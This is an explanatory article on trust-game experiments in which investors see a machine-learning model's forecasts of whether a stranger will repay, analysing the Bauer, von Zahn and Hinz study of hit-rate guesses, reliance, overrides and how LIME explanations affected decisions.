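# How people use and judge machine-learning predictions of other people's cooperation

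## The trust game, the predictor and what the experiments measure

In a trust game, one person decides whether to hand money to a stranger, and the stranger then decides whether to give any back. Economists have used this experiment since the 1990s to study cooperation. In some newer versions, the first person also sees a machine-learning model's prediction of whether that stranger will repay. The prediction may be wrong, so researchers can study whether people act on such predictions when they should and how well they estimate how often the predictions are right.

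### The game and its break-even point

Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe (1995) introduced the game as the "investment game" in *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*. Their players were anonymous and interacted only once, which removed the ordinary reasons for treating a stranger well: reputation, contracts and fear of punishment.

The amounts differ from one experiment to the next. Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023), in *Expl(AI)ned*, used a simple version in which 607 people played the investor. The investor and the borrower each start with 10 monetary units (MU), an experimental currency that the researchers later convert into real money. If the investor keeps her money, the game ends and both players have 10 MU. If she invests, she must invest all of it, and the researchers double the sum, so the borrower now holds 30 MU. He can keep everything, which leaves her with nothing, or give up 10 MU,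 which the researchers double again, so that both end with 20.

Repaying is voluntary and costs the borrower 10 MU. A borrower who cares only about his own income keeps the 30 MU, so any repayment must come from another motive, such as altruism, a dislike of unequal outcomes or a moral conviction.

Investing brings the investor 20 MU if the other player repays and 0 MU if he doesn't. If he repays with probability *p*, investing therefore brings 20*p* MU on average. Keeping the money brings 10 MU for certain, so investing earns more on average when *p* is above one half.

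This break-even point holds for an investor who is self-interested and risk-neutral, meaning that she cares only about her average payoff. If her satisfaction instead grows with the square root of her money, a standard way to model caution, she needs *p* to exceed about 0.71. An investor who also cares about the borrower can accept a lower *p*. Suppose she values each MU the borrower has at a fifth of one of her own. Keeping the money is then worth 12 to her, and investing is worth 24 if he repays and 6 if he does not, so she breaks even when *p* is one third.

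Such motives seem to be common. In *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness*, Ashraf and colleagues (2006) cite Colin Camerer's survey of the experiments, which put the average return to trust at around zero. They remark that people who saw the game purely as an investment would "keep making bad investments". One half is therefore a benchmark for earnings only. Someone who invests at *p* = 0.4 may have misjudged the odds, or may know them and like being generous, and we cannot tell which from her choice alone.

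### How a model forecasts repayment

Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz trained their model to predict repayment using data from an earlier study of their own, described in the paper's *Supplementary material*. Between 2016 and 2019, students at a large German university played a version of the game for 10 euros and filled in a long questionnaire. After the researchers cleaned the data, 1,104 people remained. They trained the model on 1,054 of them and set the other 50 aside as borrowers for the new experiment.

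The model uses ten traits: the "Big Five" personality scores (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), competitiveness, patience, gender, and whether the person has younger or older siblings. It is built from decision trees, each a short series of questions that leads to a prediction. In the example given in the investors' instructions, a person who is open to new experiences, not female and highly competitive will most likely repay. In training, the algorithm searches for the questions that best separate people who repay from people who do not. A single tree is crude, so the algorithm adds more, typically hundreds, each correcting some of the errors of the trees before it. Together the trees produce a probability of repayment for each new person. If it is above 50%, the investor reads that the borrower will most likely repay.

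A model can fit quirks of its training examples that do not recur in other people, so the 50 borrowers had to come from outside the training data. In ten-fold cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a model on nine tenths of a data set and tests it on the remaining tenth, this model was right about 74% of the time. On the 50 borrowers, it was right 69.8% of the time.

The 50 had already made their choices in the university study, before the investors made theirs. Each had stated what he or she would do if the other player handed over the money, and what he or she would do if the other player did not. Economists call this the strategy method. Brandts and Charness (2011), in *The strategy versus the direct-response method*, trace it to a 1967 article by Reinhard Selten and illustrate its advantage with a game in which only 5 of 66 first movers passed the decision to their partner. Because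 all the partners were asked in advance, the researchers got 66 answers instead of the 5 they would have had if partners had answered only when their turn came.

To score a predictor, researchers almost have to ask borrowers in advance what they would do. If an investor keeps her money, the borrower never gets to act, so only his advance answer can show whether the forecast about him was right. Without these answers, the missing data would be skewed toward borrowers with unfavorable forecasts, because investors tend to keep their money in those cases.

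People might answer a hypothetical question differently from how they would act with the money in front of them. Brandts and Charness collected 29 comparisons of the two methods; 16 showed no difference, 4 showed one and 9 were mixed. One of the four was a trust game by Marco Casari and Timothy Cason, whose borrowers returned 12.6 units on average when they responded on the spot and only 7.4 when they answered in advance. In a later experiment, *Strategy vs. direct-response method* (2026), over 8,000 online participants played a sequential prisoner's dilemma, the same kind of game that the German students played. Second movers showed the same tendency to reward cooperation under both methods. This experiment is the better guide here because it is large and uses a similar game. In any case, the advance answers decided what Bauer and colleagues' investors earned, so they are the right standard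 for the forecasts in their experiment, though they may not show how many people would repay in a live encounter.

The borrowers also had money at stake. Bauer and colleagues contacted and paid them for a random subset of the games, and told the investors that they would do this.

### Hit rate, recall and base rate

"Right 69.8% of the time" is a hit rate, which is easy to confuse with other percentages. An invented example with 100 borrowers helps to distinguish them.

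| | Forecast: will repay | Forecast: will not repay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrower repays | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Borrower does not repay | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| Total | 72 | 28 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of all borrowers who repay, here 60%. The hit rate, or accuracy, is the share of all forecasts that are correct, whether they predict repayment or not, here 64% (48 plus 16 out of 100). Recall is the share of repayers whom the predictor labels as repayers, here 48 out of 60, or 80%.

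Recall leaves out the 40 borrowers who do not repay. With a recall of 80%, the predictor's hit rate would be 48% if it got all of them wrong and 88% if it got them all right. So a high recall is only weak evidence of how often the forecasts are correct. In the experiment above, Bauer and colleagues gave their investors the recall, 79.3%. An investor who mistook this for the hit rate would have overestimated it by almost ten points.

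A predictor has to beat the base rate. Investing with everybody amounts to predicting that everybody will repay, which is correct for 60 of the 100 borrowers and has perfect recall. A hit rate of 69.8% is useful if half of all borrowers repay, but no better than investing with everybody if 70% do.

An investor who invests with all 100 borrowers ends with an average of 12 MU per borrower. If she follows every forecast in the table, she invests 72 times, collects 20 MU on 48 of those investments and keeps her 10 MU the 28 times she doesn't invest, which averages 12.4 MU per borrower. With these payoffs, always following the forecasts earns her 0.1 MU more per borrower than investing with everyone for each percentage point by which the hit rate exceeds the base rate.

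A random labeller that labels 80 of the 100 borrowers "will repay" also has a recall of 80%, because on average it identifies 48 of the 60 repayers. It labels only 8 of the 40 non-repayers correctly, so its hit rate is 56%, below the base rate. Its labels carry no information, because 60% of borrowers repay whichever label they get. An investor who follows the labels earns 11.6 MU per borrower, less than if she had ignored them.

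### Estimate, reliance and attitude

Someone who says she trusts a predictor may mean that she thinks it is usually right, that she does what it implies, or that she feels comfortable with it. Experiments measure these separately. The estimated hit rate is a participant's guess of how often the forecasts are correct; Bauer and colleagues paid participants whose guesses were close enough to the true rate. Reliance is acting as a forecast implies, and an override is acting against it. A stated attitude is an answer to a question such as "Do you trust this system?"

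*Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) makes much the same distinctions between perceived trustworthiness, trust as an attitude and trusting behaviour, and gives cases where they don't match. In one cross-cultural study, people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, yet changed their judgements about equally after advice from either. Attitudes are also measured imprecisely, since many questionnaires mix "is it reliable?" with "do you trust it?"

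*Two distinct and separable processes underlie individual differences in algorithm adherence* (Fenneman, Sickmann and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment on investment funds that distinguishes people's estimates from their reliance. Each participant played four games of 24 rounds, two with a human fund manager and two with an algorithm, and the researchers matched the funds so that humans and algorithms delivered nearly identical returns. Every round, participants forecast the fund's return, with a bonus for accuracy, and then chose whether to invest. The researchers could therefore measure both the return a person expected from a manager and the lowest expected return at which that person would invest. Both differed between human and algorithmic managers, by amounts that varied from person to person, and both helped to predict who favoured algorithms, but the two were uncorrelated across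 people. The study supports the general distinction between estimate and reliance, but it does not measure the size of the gap in a trust game, because its algorithm managed a fund and did not predict anyone's cooperation.

In a trust game, an investor can judge a predictor's accuracy correctly and still use it badly, even if she has no feelings about algorithms. Suppose she correctly guesses that the random labeller is right 56% of the time. Because that is more often than not, she keeps her money whenever it says "will not repay". She forgoes 2 MU on average each time, because 60% of those borrowers would have repaid.

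Her mistake is to treat the overall hit rate as the chance that this forecast is right. An investor can also misjudge the predictor's accuracy and still make good decisions. If she believes that the predictor in the table is right 95% of the time, she greatly overestimates it, but if she follows all its forecasts, she does as well as anyone can who has only the forecasts.

All of this concerns trust in a forecast about a human partner. Everett and colleagues describe adapted games that involve trust in a machine partner instead, where an AI plays the borrower and decides how much to return.

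### Appropriate reliance

Researchers usually say that reliance is appropriate when people follow correct advice and reject incorrect advice. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023) measures this with two frequencies: how often people follow advice when it is correct, and how often they override it when it is wrong. It is useful to keep these separate because a person who follows all advice scores perfectly on the first and zero on the second.

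But the investor does not know which forecasts are wrong. In the table, 24 of the 72 "will repay" forecasts are wrong. If nothing on her screen distinguishes those 24 borrowers from the other 48, each of the 72 has a two-thirds chance of repaying, and she should invest with them all. The usual definition would still count 24 cases of over-reliance. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) object that this definition conflates forming a correct belief about the chance that the advice is right with choosing well given that belief. They also point to a contradiction it produces in published work. People with AI advice often do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they rely on it too little, yet the usual scoring attributes most of the loss to bad advice that they accepted.

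Their own definition looks only at cases where the advice differs from what the person would have chosen alone. The reliance level is the probability that she goes with the advice in those cases:

γ = Pr(final choice = AI's recommendation | AI's recommendation ≠ her own)

The appropriate level is the γ of a rational decision-maker with the same information. Anything above it is over-reliance and anything below it under-reliance.

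An investor who would otherwise invest with everybody disagrees with the predictor in the table about the 28 borrowers with a "will not repay" forecast. Of these, 12 (43%) would repay, which is below the break-even point, so the appropriate level is 100% if she has no other information. The random labeller has the same recall, but she disagrees with it about 20 borrowers, 60% of whom would repay, so the appropriate level is zero.

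How much people earn depends on which forecasts they override as well as how many. Suppose two investors each override 10 of the 28 negative forecasts, so their reliance levels are identical. If one judges borrowers well and picks 10 who repay, she earns 100 MU more than she would by following every forecast. If the other picks 10 who do not repay, he earns 100 MU less. Guo and colleagues therefore split the money that people fail to earn into reliance loss, from following forecasts too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss, from following the wrong ones. To compute either, a researcher has to know what each person would have done without the forecast.

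In a trust game, people rely on forecasts appropriately when they follow the correct ones and override the wrong ones, as far as the available information allows.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Much of the older research asked more broadly whether people avoid algorithms or prefer them. Algorithm aversion is a reluctance to use an algorithm's advice, even when it is better than a human's. The name comes from a 2015 paper by Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues, who found that people abandon algorithms after seeing them err. Algorithm appreciation, a term from Jennifer Logg and colleagues in 2019, is a preference for an algorithm's advice over a human's. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of economic experiments, treats both as dependent on the setting. Meta-analyses are consistent with this. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results on consumers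 and found a small average aversion, about a fifth of a standard deviation, which varied with the domain and the label the researchers gave the AI. Another meta-analysis, of 163 studies, found appreciation only where people think the AI is more capable than a human and see no need for a personal touch, according to MIT's *How we really judge AI*. People could show either aversion or appreciation towards a forecast about one particular stranger, because they might see repayment as a statistical matter or as something to judge person by person.

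## How accurately investors guessed the predictor's hit rate

The experiment by Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz directly measured how well people estimate the accuracy of a predictor of cooperation. Each investor saw forecasts about twenty borrowers and guessed what percentage were correct. The average guess was about 71%, and the true figure was about 70%. But the investors guessed before learning what any borrower had done, so they could not check the forecasts. They had also read that the predictor's recall was 79.3%, which may have led them to guess in the seventies.

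### Forty decisions without feedback

The 607 participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and all played the investor. In each round, an investor saw ten traits of a new borrower and decided whether to keep her 10 MU or invest them. She had to wait at least five seconds before submitting her choice, so that she could not just click through.

She first made ten decisions without help, then twenty about other borrowers with the predictor's forecast shown alongside their traits. Finally, she decided again about the first ten borrowers, without forecasts. The researchers shuffled the order and did not point out that these were the same borrowers. They could then compare her first and last ten decisions to see what she had learned from the predictor.

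Just before and just after the twenty forecasts, the investor also decided about one extra borrower. She could see only three of the borrower's traits and chose which three, which gave the researchers a measure of what she considered informative.

Each investor met a random selection of the 50 borrowers from the earlier university study. The researchers had described their plan in advance in *(Tho)roughly Explained* (2020), an entry in the AEA RCT Registry, the American Economic Association's public register of experiments. According to the entry, they used only borrowers who would keep their money if the other player kept hers. This excluded people who give unconditionally, so the predictor had to distinguish people who return a favour from people who always keep the money.

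Investors earned an average of $5.52 for about 27 minutes, including a fixed fee of $4. They learned the results of the games that counted toward their pay only after making all their decisions and guesses. Bauer and colleagues withheld the results until then because investors who saw them might have developed their own strategies, which would have made the effect of the explanations harder to isolate. They also argue that the situation is realistic, since an employer who follows a forecast about a job applicant may wait a long time to find out whether it was right, and never finds out about the applicants she rejects. Still, they list the missing feedback as a limitation.

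The investors learned about the predictor's quality from its description. Before the twenty forecasts, they read how its decision trees work and that it used only the ten traits they could see themselves. They also read that models of this kind are "among the most powerful Machine Learning algorithms currently available", and that in a test the predictor had reached a recall of 79.3%, meaning that it recognises "roughly 4 out of 5 people who actually reciprocate". The researchers gave this detail to reduce initial scepticism, but they did not disclose the hit rate.

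### What the explanations displayed

Of the 607 investors, 306 saw forecasts without explanations. The other 301 saw each forecast with a feature-based explanation, which showed a coloured bar beside each of the borrower's ten traits. Green bars marked traits that had moved the forecast towards repayment, red bars marked traits that had moved it away, and longer bars meant a stronger effect.

The researchers computed the bars with LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations), a common method for explaining models that are too complicated to read directly. For a given borrower, LIME generates many artificial borrowers with slightly different traits and runs the predictor on each of them. It then fits a simple formula to the results, giving the most weight to the artificial borrowers who most resemble the real one. In this formula, each trait adds to or subtracts from the predicted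 chance of repayment, and the bars show these amounts. In the researchers' illustration, being male might lower one highly competitive man's predicted chance by 10%, and being competitive might raise it by 5%. The method is called local because the same traits could count differently for someone else.

In this predictor, competitiveness usually counted heavily against a borrower. Its average contribution, ignoring the sign, was 0.13, compared with 0.07 each for patience and gender and 0.03 for agreeableness, according to the 2021 working paper by Bauer and colleagues. In the investors' first ten decisions, though, agreeableness influenced them most.

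The explanations did change which traits investors chose to see. When investors could pick three traits, the share who picked competitiveness rose from 56.5% before they saw forecasts with explanations to 74.1% afterward. That share barely changed among investors who saw forecasts without explanations.

None of this showed investors how often the predictor was right. LIME shows how a model arrives at a forecast, and its bars look just as tidy when the model is usually wrong. An investor could still have used them to form her own view of the predictor's accuracy. For example, if she was sure that agreeable people repay and saw that the predictor gave agreeableness little weight, she had a reason to doubt its accuracy.

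### The guesses

The researchers asked each investor to estimate, from 0% to 100%, how often the predictor had been correct about the first ten people for whom she saw forecasts, and how often about the second ten. They defined a correct forecast, so the question was clearly about the hit rate and not the recall. They paid for guesses that were close enough.

It is less clear when the investors answered. The plan in the AEA RCT Registry was to ask them after each block of ten rounds. In the instructions in Bauer and colleagues' supplement, both questions come after the twentieth round. Those instructions also mention three guesses but describe only two.

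| | Plain forecasts | Explained forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | 306 | 301 |
| Mean guess | 71.8% | 70.6% |
| Median guess | 75% | 75% |
| Investors who guessed 75% or more | 167 | 161 |

The means and medians come from the working paper, where the researchers also split the investors into those who guessed at least 75% and those who guessed less. The last row is calculated from the number of decisions they analysed in each group. The published paper swaps the two means, giving 71.8% for explained forecasts, but the difference between them is too small for this to matter much.

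The two means differ by 1.2 points, with a p-value of 0.751. If explanations had no effect on the guesses, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about three times in four. The researchers made this comparison to help understand why investors with explanations gave the forecasts less weight in their decisions. The similar guesses suggest that lower perceived accuracy was not the reason. The researchers do not discuss whether the guesses were correct.

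The researchers reported in the registry entry that dropout was correlated with the version of the experiment people were in, but they gave no numbers. This weakens the comparison between the groups, because the people who remained in each may not have been quite alike. The entry also lists 603 participants and 56 borrowers, while the paper reports 607 and 50.

Bauer and colleagues report hit rates of 74% in cross-validation, 69.8% for the 50 borrowers, and 69.3% in the cases that investors actually encountered. The last is the fairest standard, because the question was about the forecasts that each investor had just seen. The two mean guesses were 2.5 and 1.3 points above it, and both were within 3.4 points of the cross-validated figure.

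The median guess was almost six points too high, further off than the mean. In both groups the mean was lower than the median, probably because some very low guesses pulled it down towards the true hit rate.

### From a recall of 79.3% to a hit rate

Suppose an investor wanted to work out the hit rate from the recall she had been given. She would need two more numbers: the base rate, and the share of non-repayers whom the predictor labels correctly. The hit rate is

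recall × base rate + share of non-repayers labelled correctly × (1 − base rate).

The next table uses the disclosed recall of 79.3% and gives the hit rate for three base rates.

| Base rate | Predictor labels no non-repayer correctly | Labels half of them correctly | Labels all of them correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 65% | 90% |
| 60% | 48% | 68% | 88% |
| 80% | 63% | 73% | 83% |

The last row is the realistic one. The statistical tables in the supplement by Bauer and colleagues cover 12,140 decisions that investors made with a forecast, and in 9,752 of them the borrower was someone who would repay, a base rate of 80%. When so many people repay, most correct forecasts are about repayers, and a recall of 79.3% puts the hit rate between 63% and 83%. An investor who knew the base rate could therefore have guessed the hit rate fairly well without looking at any forecast, but nobody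 told the investors the base rate.

Recall and the hit rate are the same at any base rate when the predictor is equally accurate for repayers and non-repayers. This was nearly true in the experiment, since the forecasts investors encountered were correct for 69.7% of the people who would repay and 67.7% of those who would not. Mistaking recall for the hit rate would therefore have done almost no harm if investors had read the recall for the borrowers they met. Instead they read a recall of 79.3%, which the instructions describe only as the result of "a test".

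An investor who repeated the disclosed number would therefore have guessed too high, mainly because the number did not hold for these borrowers. An investor who did the calculation correctly would have guessed too high for the same reason.

Of every 100 borrowers for whom investors saw a forecast, about 80 would repay. The predictor correctly labelled 56 of these and 14 of the other 20, so about 70 of its forecasts were correct. Predicting repayment every time would have been correct for about 80. The investors' average guess was close to the true hit rate, but without knowing the base rate of repayment, they could not tell that the hit rate was below it.

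### Judgement or anchoring

Anchoring means that people's estimates tend to move towards a number they have recently seen, even if that number is the answer to a different question. Investors had to name a percentage and had little other information, so "79.3%" and "4 out of 5" were obvious anchors.

Most investors did not simply copy the figure, which would have meant guessing 79% or 80%. At least half of the investors in each group guessed 75% or less. They may still have anchored on the figure, for example by starting from 80%, reflecting that such claims tend to be optimistic, and settling on 75%.

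The two groups' median guesses were identical, which fits this account. Investors with explanations saw much more of the predictor's workings, and they changed their minds about which traits matter. If people had based their guesses on what they saw of the predictor during the twenty rounds, we would expect the explanations to have changed those guesses too. The medians would match if both groups relied mainly on something they shared, such as the instructions they had all read.

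A 2019 study by Ming Yin, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and Hanna Wallach, which Bauer and colleagues cite in the working paper, also offers some support. It found that telling people a model's test accuracy affects their trust in it, but less so once they have seen how accurate the model is in use. Bauer and colleagues' investors had not seen this when they guessed, so the disclosed figure should have had its full effect. The evidence is indirect, because Yin and colleagues disclosed accuracy rather than recall.

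However, investors could also have made these guesses without an anchor. Someone who believes the predictor is better than chance, but has no idea by how much, might guess 75% because it is halfway between chance (50%) and perfect accuracy (100%).

Investors could have judged the predictor by comparing each forecast with their own impression of the borrower, but those impressions were a poor standard. In the first ten rounds, investors made the more profitable choice only 60.5% of the time. Their guesses of the hit rate also don't seem to reflect how often they agreed with the forecasts. Investors acted as the forecast implied in 77% of cases when it was plain and 72% when it was explained. If they had equated agreement with accuracy, their guesses should have differed by about five points between the two conditions, but they differed by 1.2.

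She could also have noticed how often the predictor was optimistic. From the whole-number figures above, it said "will repay" about 62 times in 100 (56 times correctly and 6 times wrongly). With this share, the disclosed recall and a belief about the base rate, it is possible to calculate a hit rate. If *L* is the share of "will repay" forecasts, *r* the recall and *b* the base rate, then

hit rate = 1 − *L* + (2*r* − 1) × *b*.

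With *L* = 0.62 and *r* = 0.793, this comes to 0.38 + 0.586*b*. An investor who believed that 55% of borrowers repay would get 70%, which is almost exactly right. One who believed that 75% repay, which is much closer to the truth, would get 82%. The second investor's answer is worse because the disclosed recall was too high, and the first investor's underestimate of repayment happens to offset that error.

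A sensible person with this information could reach 70% only by being wrong about something else. Probably very few investors did this kind of algebra, but it is a reason to be careful about reading much into how close the average guess was to the truth.

Investors who guessed a hit rate of at least 75% gave the forecasts nearly twice as much weight as those who guessed lower. In the working paper, Bauer and colleagues estimated how closely investment decisions followed the forecasts, using a standardised regression coefficient. With plain forecasts, the coefficient was 0.285 among the high guessers and 0.150 among the rest. With explained forecasts, it was 0.214 and 0.123. The high guessers also seem to have learned more from the explanations. After the predictor was removed, only the high guessers in the explained group held competitiveness against borrowers significantly more than before.

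This is good evidence that the guesses reflect an opinion that matters for behaviour, but we can learn little from it about where that opinion came from. Investors guessed after making their decisions, so the decisions could even have influenced the guesses. An investor who had followed most of the forecasts might have concluded that she must think highly of them.

Anchoring combined with some caution seems the most likely explanation. The investors had a prominent number, a reason to discount it, and no results they could use to correct their guesses. Their average guess was close to the true hit rate partly because the predictor did worse on these borrowers than in the test they had read about. If it had matched its 79.3% recall from that test and done equally well on non-repayers, the same guesses would have been about eight percentage points too low.

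A fairly simple experiment could test whether people judge the forecasts themselves or anchor on the disclosed recall. Everyone would see the same forecasts, but some people would be told that the recall is 60%, others that it is 95%, and others nothing. An average guess near 70% in every group would mean that people were judging the forecasts, while one that followed the disclosed number would mean they were anchoring. Bauer and colleagues' data cannot be used to tell which happened, because all 607 investors in their experiment read the same figure.

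### Individual guesses

Bauer and colleagues do not report the spread of the guesses, so the 72% average does not show how many investors were well calibrated. If 300 people all guessed 72%, everyone would be well calibrated, but the average would be the same if 150 guessed 95% and 150 guessed 49%, when nobody would be. The paper also does not report whether the guesses changed from the first block to the second, and the data are not public, according to the AEA RCT Registry.

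In the median split, more than half of the investors (328 of 607) guessed 75% or more, overestimating the hit rate by at least five points. For the mean to be 71.8%, the 139 investors with plain forecasts who guessed less than 75% must have averaged 68% or lower, and they averaged 68% only if all the high guessers said exactly 75%. If the high guessers averaged 80%, which seems more plausible, the low guessers averaged 62%. The high guessers were then about ten points too high and the low guessers about seven points too low, and these errors largely cancelled out in the mean.

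Even the full spread would be hard to interpret, because each investor was guessing about her own two sets of ten forecasts. If the predictor was right about 35 of the 50 borrowers, or 70%, it would be right about exactly seven in a random set of ten only 30% of the time. An investor who knew the 70% rate and always guessed it would still, by chance, be off by more than ten points in about a quarter of the sets.

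The same variation could have been used, though, to test whether people can tell good forecasts from bad ones. Some investors happened to get nine correct forecasts out of ten, and others got only five. If people can tell the difference, the first group should have guessed a higher hit rate. If they merely adjusted a number from the instructions, their guesses should be unrelated to the predictor's accuracy in each block. The researchers recorded the data needed for this comparison but do not report it.

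## Whether those investors relied on the forecasts appropriately

The investors followed most of the forecasts, but they would have earned more by following all of them. They acted against 22.6% of the forecasts shown without an explanation and 27.8% of those shown with one, and about two thirds or more of these overrides cost them money. Investors who saw explanations made worse decisions with the forecasts than they had made without them.

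### Decisions with and without the forecasts

Bauer and colleagues counted a decision as payoff-maximising if the investor invested with someone who would repay, or kept her money when the other person would not repay. The last row of the table shows the score she would have received if she had followed every forecast.

| | Plain forecasts | Explained forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff-maximising decisions, first ten rounds without forecasts | 60.3% | 60.7% |
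| Payoff-maximising decisions, twenty rounds with forecasts | 63.1% | 57.5% |
| Forecasts overridden | 22.6% | 27.8% |
| Score from always following the predictor | 69.8% | 69.8% |

Investors who saw forecasts without explanations gained 2.8 percentage points, out of the 9.5 they could have gained by following every forecast, while those who also saw explanations lost 3.2 points. Each investor met different borrowers in the two stages, so comparing the two groups (63.1% without explanations, 57.5% with them) is more reliable than comparing the stages.

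A payoff-maximising decision earns 10 MU more than the alternative. Since about 80% of borrowers would repay, the scores correspond to earnings of roughly 14.3 MU per round with plain forecasts and 13.8 MU with explained ones. Investors would have earned 15.0 MU by always following the predictor and 16.1 MU by investing with everybody.

Investors followed the forecasts in 77.4% of their choices, but they would often have made the same choice anyway. Because they saw each forecast before choosing, we can only roughly estimate how often it changed their decision. In the first ten rounds, they invested about 64% of the time, and about 62% of the forecasts were positive. If their own inclinations had been unrelated to the forecasts, they would have disagreed with about 46% of them. They overrode 23%, so they gave way in about half of the disagreements when the forecasts came without explanations.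 With explanations, they gave way in about 40%. These are rough estimates of the reliance level that Guo and colleagues define. They are probably too high, because investors' inclinations and the forecasts drew on the same traits and must have agreed somewhat more often than chance.

### How many of the overrides were right

An override is right when the forecast is wrong. Bauer and colleagues do not report how often overrides were right, but this can be calculated from the figures in the table.

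Let *h* be the predictor's hit rate, *o* the share of forecasts that investors override and *q* the share of overrides that are right. An investor who follows everything scores *h*. Each wrong override turns a correct decision into an incorrect one, and each right override does the opposite, so

score = *h* − *o*(1 − *q*) + *oq* = *h* − *o* + 2*oq*.

Solving for *q* gives

*q* = ½ − (*h* − score) / 2*o*.

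Investors were right in about 35% of the cases where they overrode a plain forecast (0.5 − 0.067/0.452) and about 28% of the cases where they overrode an explained one (0.5 − 0.123/0.556). An investor who overrode forecasts at random would have been right about 30% of the time, because the predictor was wrong that often.

The calculation assumes that the predictor's hit rate for the 50 borrowers, 69.8%, held in both groups. If we instead use the 69.3% that Bauer and colleagues report for the forecasts investors actually encountered, the shares become 36% and 29%, compared with 31% if investors had overridden forecasts at random.

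Investors who saw plain forecasts rightly overrode them in about 8 of every 100 decisions and wrongly overrode them in about 15. Adding explanations raised the number of wrong overrides to about 20 and left the number of right ones almost unchanged.

### Overriding "will repay" and "will not repay"

With plain forecasts, 35% is better than 30%, so investors may have had some skill in spotting wrong forecasts. To check, we have to separate the two kinds of forecast.

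An investor who overrides a "will repay" forecast makes one fewer investment than the predictor recommends, and one who overrides a "will not repay" forecast makes one more. The predictor recommended about 62 investments per 100 decisions. The published scores imply that investors made about 60 with plain forecasts and about 55 with explanations. We can combine these differences with the total number of overrides to work out how many there were of each kind. With plain forecasts, about 12 of the 22.6 overrides were against positive forecasts and about 10 were against negative ones. With explanations, about 18 of the 27.8 overrides were against positive forecasts and about 10 were against negative ones.

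| | "Will repay" | "Will not repay" |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all forecasts | 62% | 38% |
| Borrowers who would in fact repay | 90% | 65% |
| Overridden, plain forecasts | 20% | 27% |
| Overridden, explained forecasts | 29% | 27% |

So explanations hardly changed how investors responded to negative forecasts. The additional overrides came from investors who kept their money even though the predictor had forecast repayment.

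The table also accounts for the apparent skill. A random override is right 10% of the time when the forecast is positive and 65% of the time when it is negative. If investors had overridden each kind of forecast as often as they did but picked the borrowers at random, about 35% of overrides would have been right in the plain group and 30% in the explained group. Their actual overrides were right about as often, so neither group seems to have gained anything by choosing which borrowers to make exceptions for. Investors with plain forecasts beat the 30% only because they overrode negative forecasts more readily than positive ones, which investors with explanations did not do.

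This is unsurprising, because investors could barely tell good borrowers from bad ones by their traits alone. In the first ten rounds, when they decided without help, they invested with 66% of the borrowers who would repay and 59% of those who would not. Some overrides may also have been careless, since only one of the twenty rounds counted towards an investor's pay and a thoughtless click cost her little on average.

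Whether the investors relied on the forecasts appropriately depends on what they could have known. An investor who believed that the predictor was right about 70% of the time, and who had no idea how many people repay, had good reason to follow every forecast. By that standard, both groups relied on the forecasts too little. But 65% of the borrowers with a "will not repay" forecast would have repaid, which is above the break-even point of 50%. An investor who knew this would have invested with everybody, following the positive forecasts and ignoring the negative ones. By this standard, the investors relied too little on positive forecasts and far too much on negative ones.

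The first standard is fairer to the investors, since nobody told them the base rate. It also shows why their performance is a poor guide to how much a better predictor would help. Investors could have done much better by always following the forecasts than they did by deciding on their own, so Bauer and colleagues conclude in their supplement that the forecasts had economic value. But telling the investors to invest every time would have helped them more.

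### How explanations produced bad overrides

The additional overrides were concentrated on borrowers with the highest competitiveness score. When such a borrower was forecast to repay, investors with explanations kept their money in 46.5% of cases, compared with 21.2% for investors with plain forecasts. For other borrowers forecast to repay, the rates were 23% and 19.4%.

Investors almost always lost money by overriding positive forecasts for highly competitive borrowers. Those who saw explanations followed these forecasts 53.5% of the time, and 53.5% of their decisions about these borrowers maximised their payoff. For investors who saw only the forecasts, the figures were 78.8% and 78.9%. The close match in both groups suggests that practically all of these borrowers would have repaid.

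We estimate that this contributed about two thirds of the 5.6-point difference in score between the groups. We infer from the override rates that about a quarter of the positive forecasts, or 15 of every 100 decisions, concerned highly competitive borrowers. Investors with explanations overrode these forecasts at a rate 25 percentage points higher than the other group, so they made nearly four fewer correct decisions per 100.

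The screen showed a long red bar beside competitiveness if the borrower was highly competitive. But the prediction that the borrower would probably repay already accounted for that trait, so an investor who marked the borrower down because of the red bar was counting the same evidence twice.

Investors were already wary of competitive people in the first ten rounds. They invested with 56.3% of the most competitive borrowers and 69.5% of the others, although the two groups were almost equally likely to repay (77.4% and 79.8%). The red bars seemed to confirm this suspicion, which persisted after the predictor was removed. In the last ten rounds, without the predictor, investors who had seen explanations invested with 44.7% of the most competitive borrowers, compared with 54.7% for investors who had seen plain forecasts. Both groups of investors invested equally often with other borrowers.

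The lasting damage was probably smaller than the published summary suggests. For the last ten rounds, Bauer and colleagues report scores of 62.7% for investors who had seen plain forecasts and 56.5% for the other group, a gap of six points. However, their separate figures for the most competitive borrowers and for everyone else average to about 60.7% in the plain-forecast group, which also fits their other performance measures for those rounds. If 62.7% is an error, the gap was about four points, and investors who had seen plain forecasts ended up deciding about as well as they had at the beginning.

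Explanations had a different effect on how investors weighed agreeableness, which had influenced them most at first but hardly affected the predictions. Investors gave it less weight while the bars were on the screen, then went back to weighing it as they had before when the bars disappeared. Bauer and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, in which people kept only the lessons that agreed with what they already believed.

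The trust game alone can't establish this. Competitiveness had both the longest bars and the more welcome message, and people might remember a long red bar better than a short one. A second experiment in the same paper is more informative, although it concerned flats rather than people. Before and after estimating prices, 153 property experts used sliders to state how much a flat's location, its balcony and the local share of Green voters add to or subtract from its price. Between the two rounds of sliders, some of them saw a model's price predictions with explanations.

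The experts' beliefs moved towards the explanations, and followed them about 50% more closely when an explanation matched the direction of the expert's original belief. The difference was clear only for beliefs the experts had been confident about. Because the researchers measured each belief directly and accounted for the size of the effect each explanation showed, this result is better evidence of confirmation bias than the investors' choices are. It supports the proposed mechanism, but the property experts were not deciding whether to trust anybody, so it is weak evidence of how large the effect would be in a trust game.

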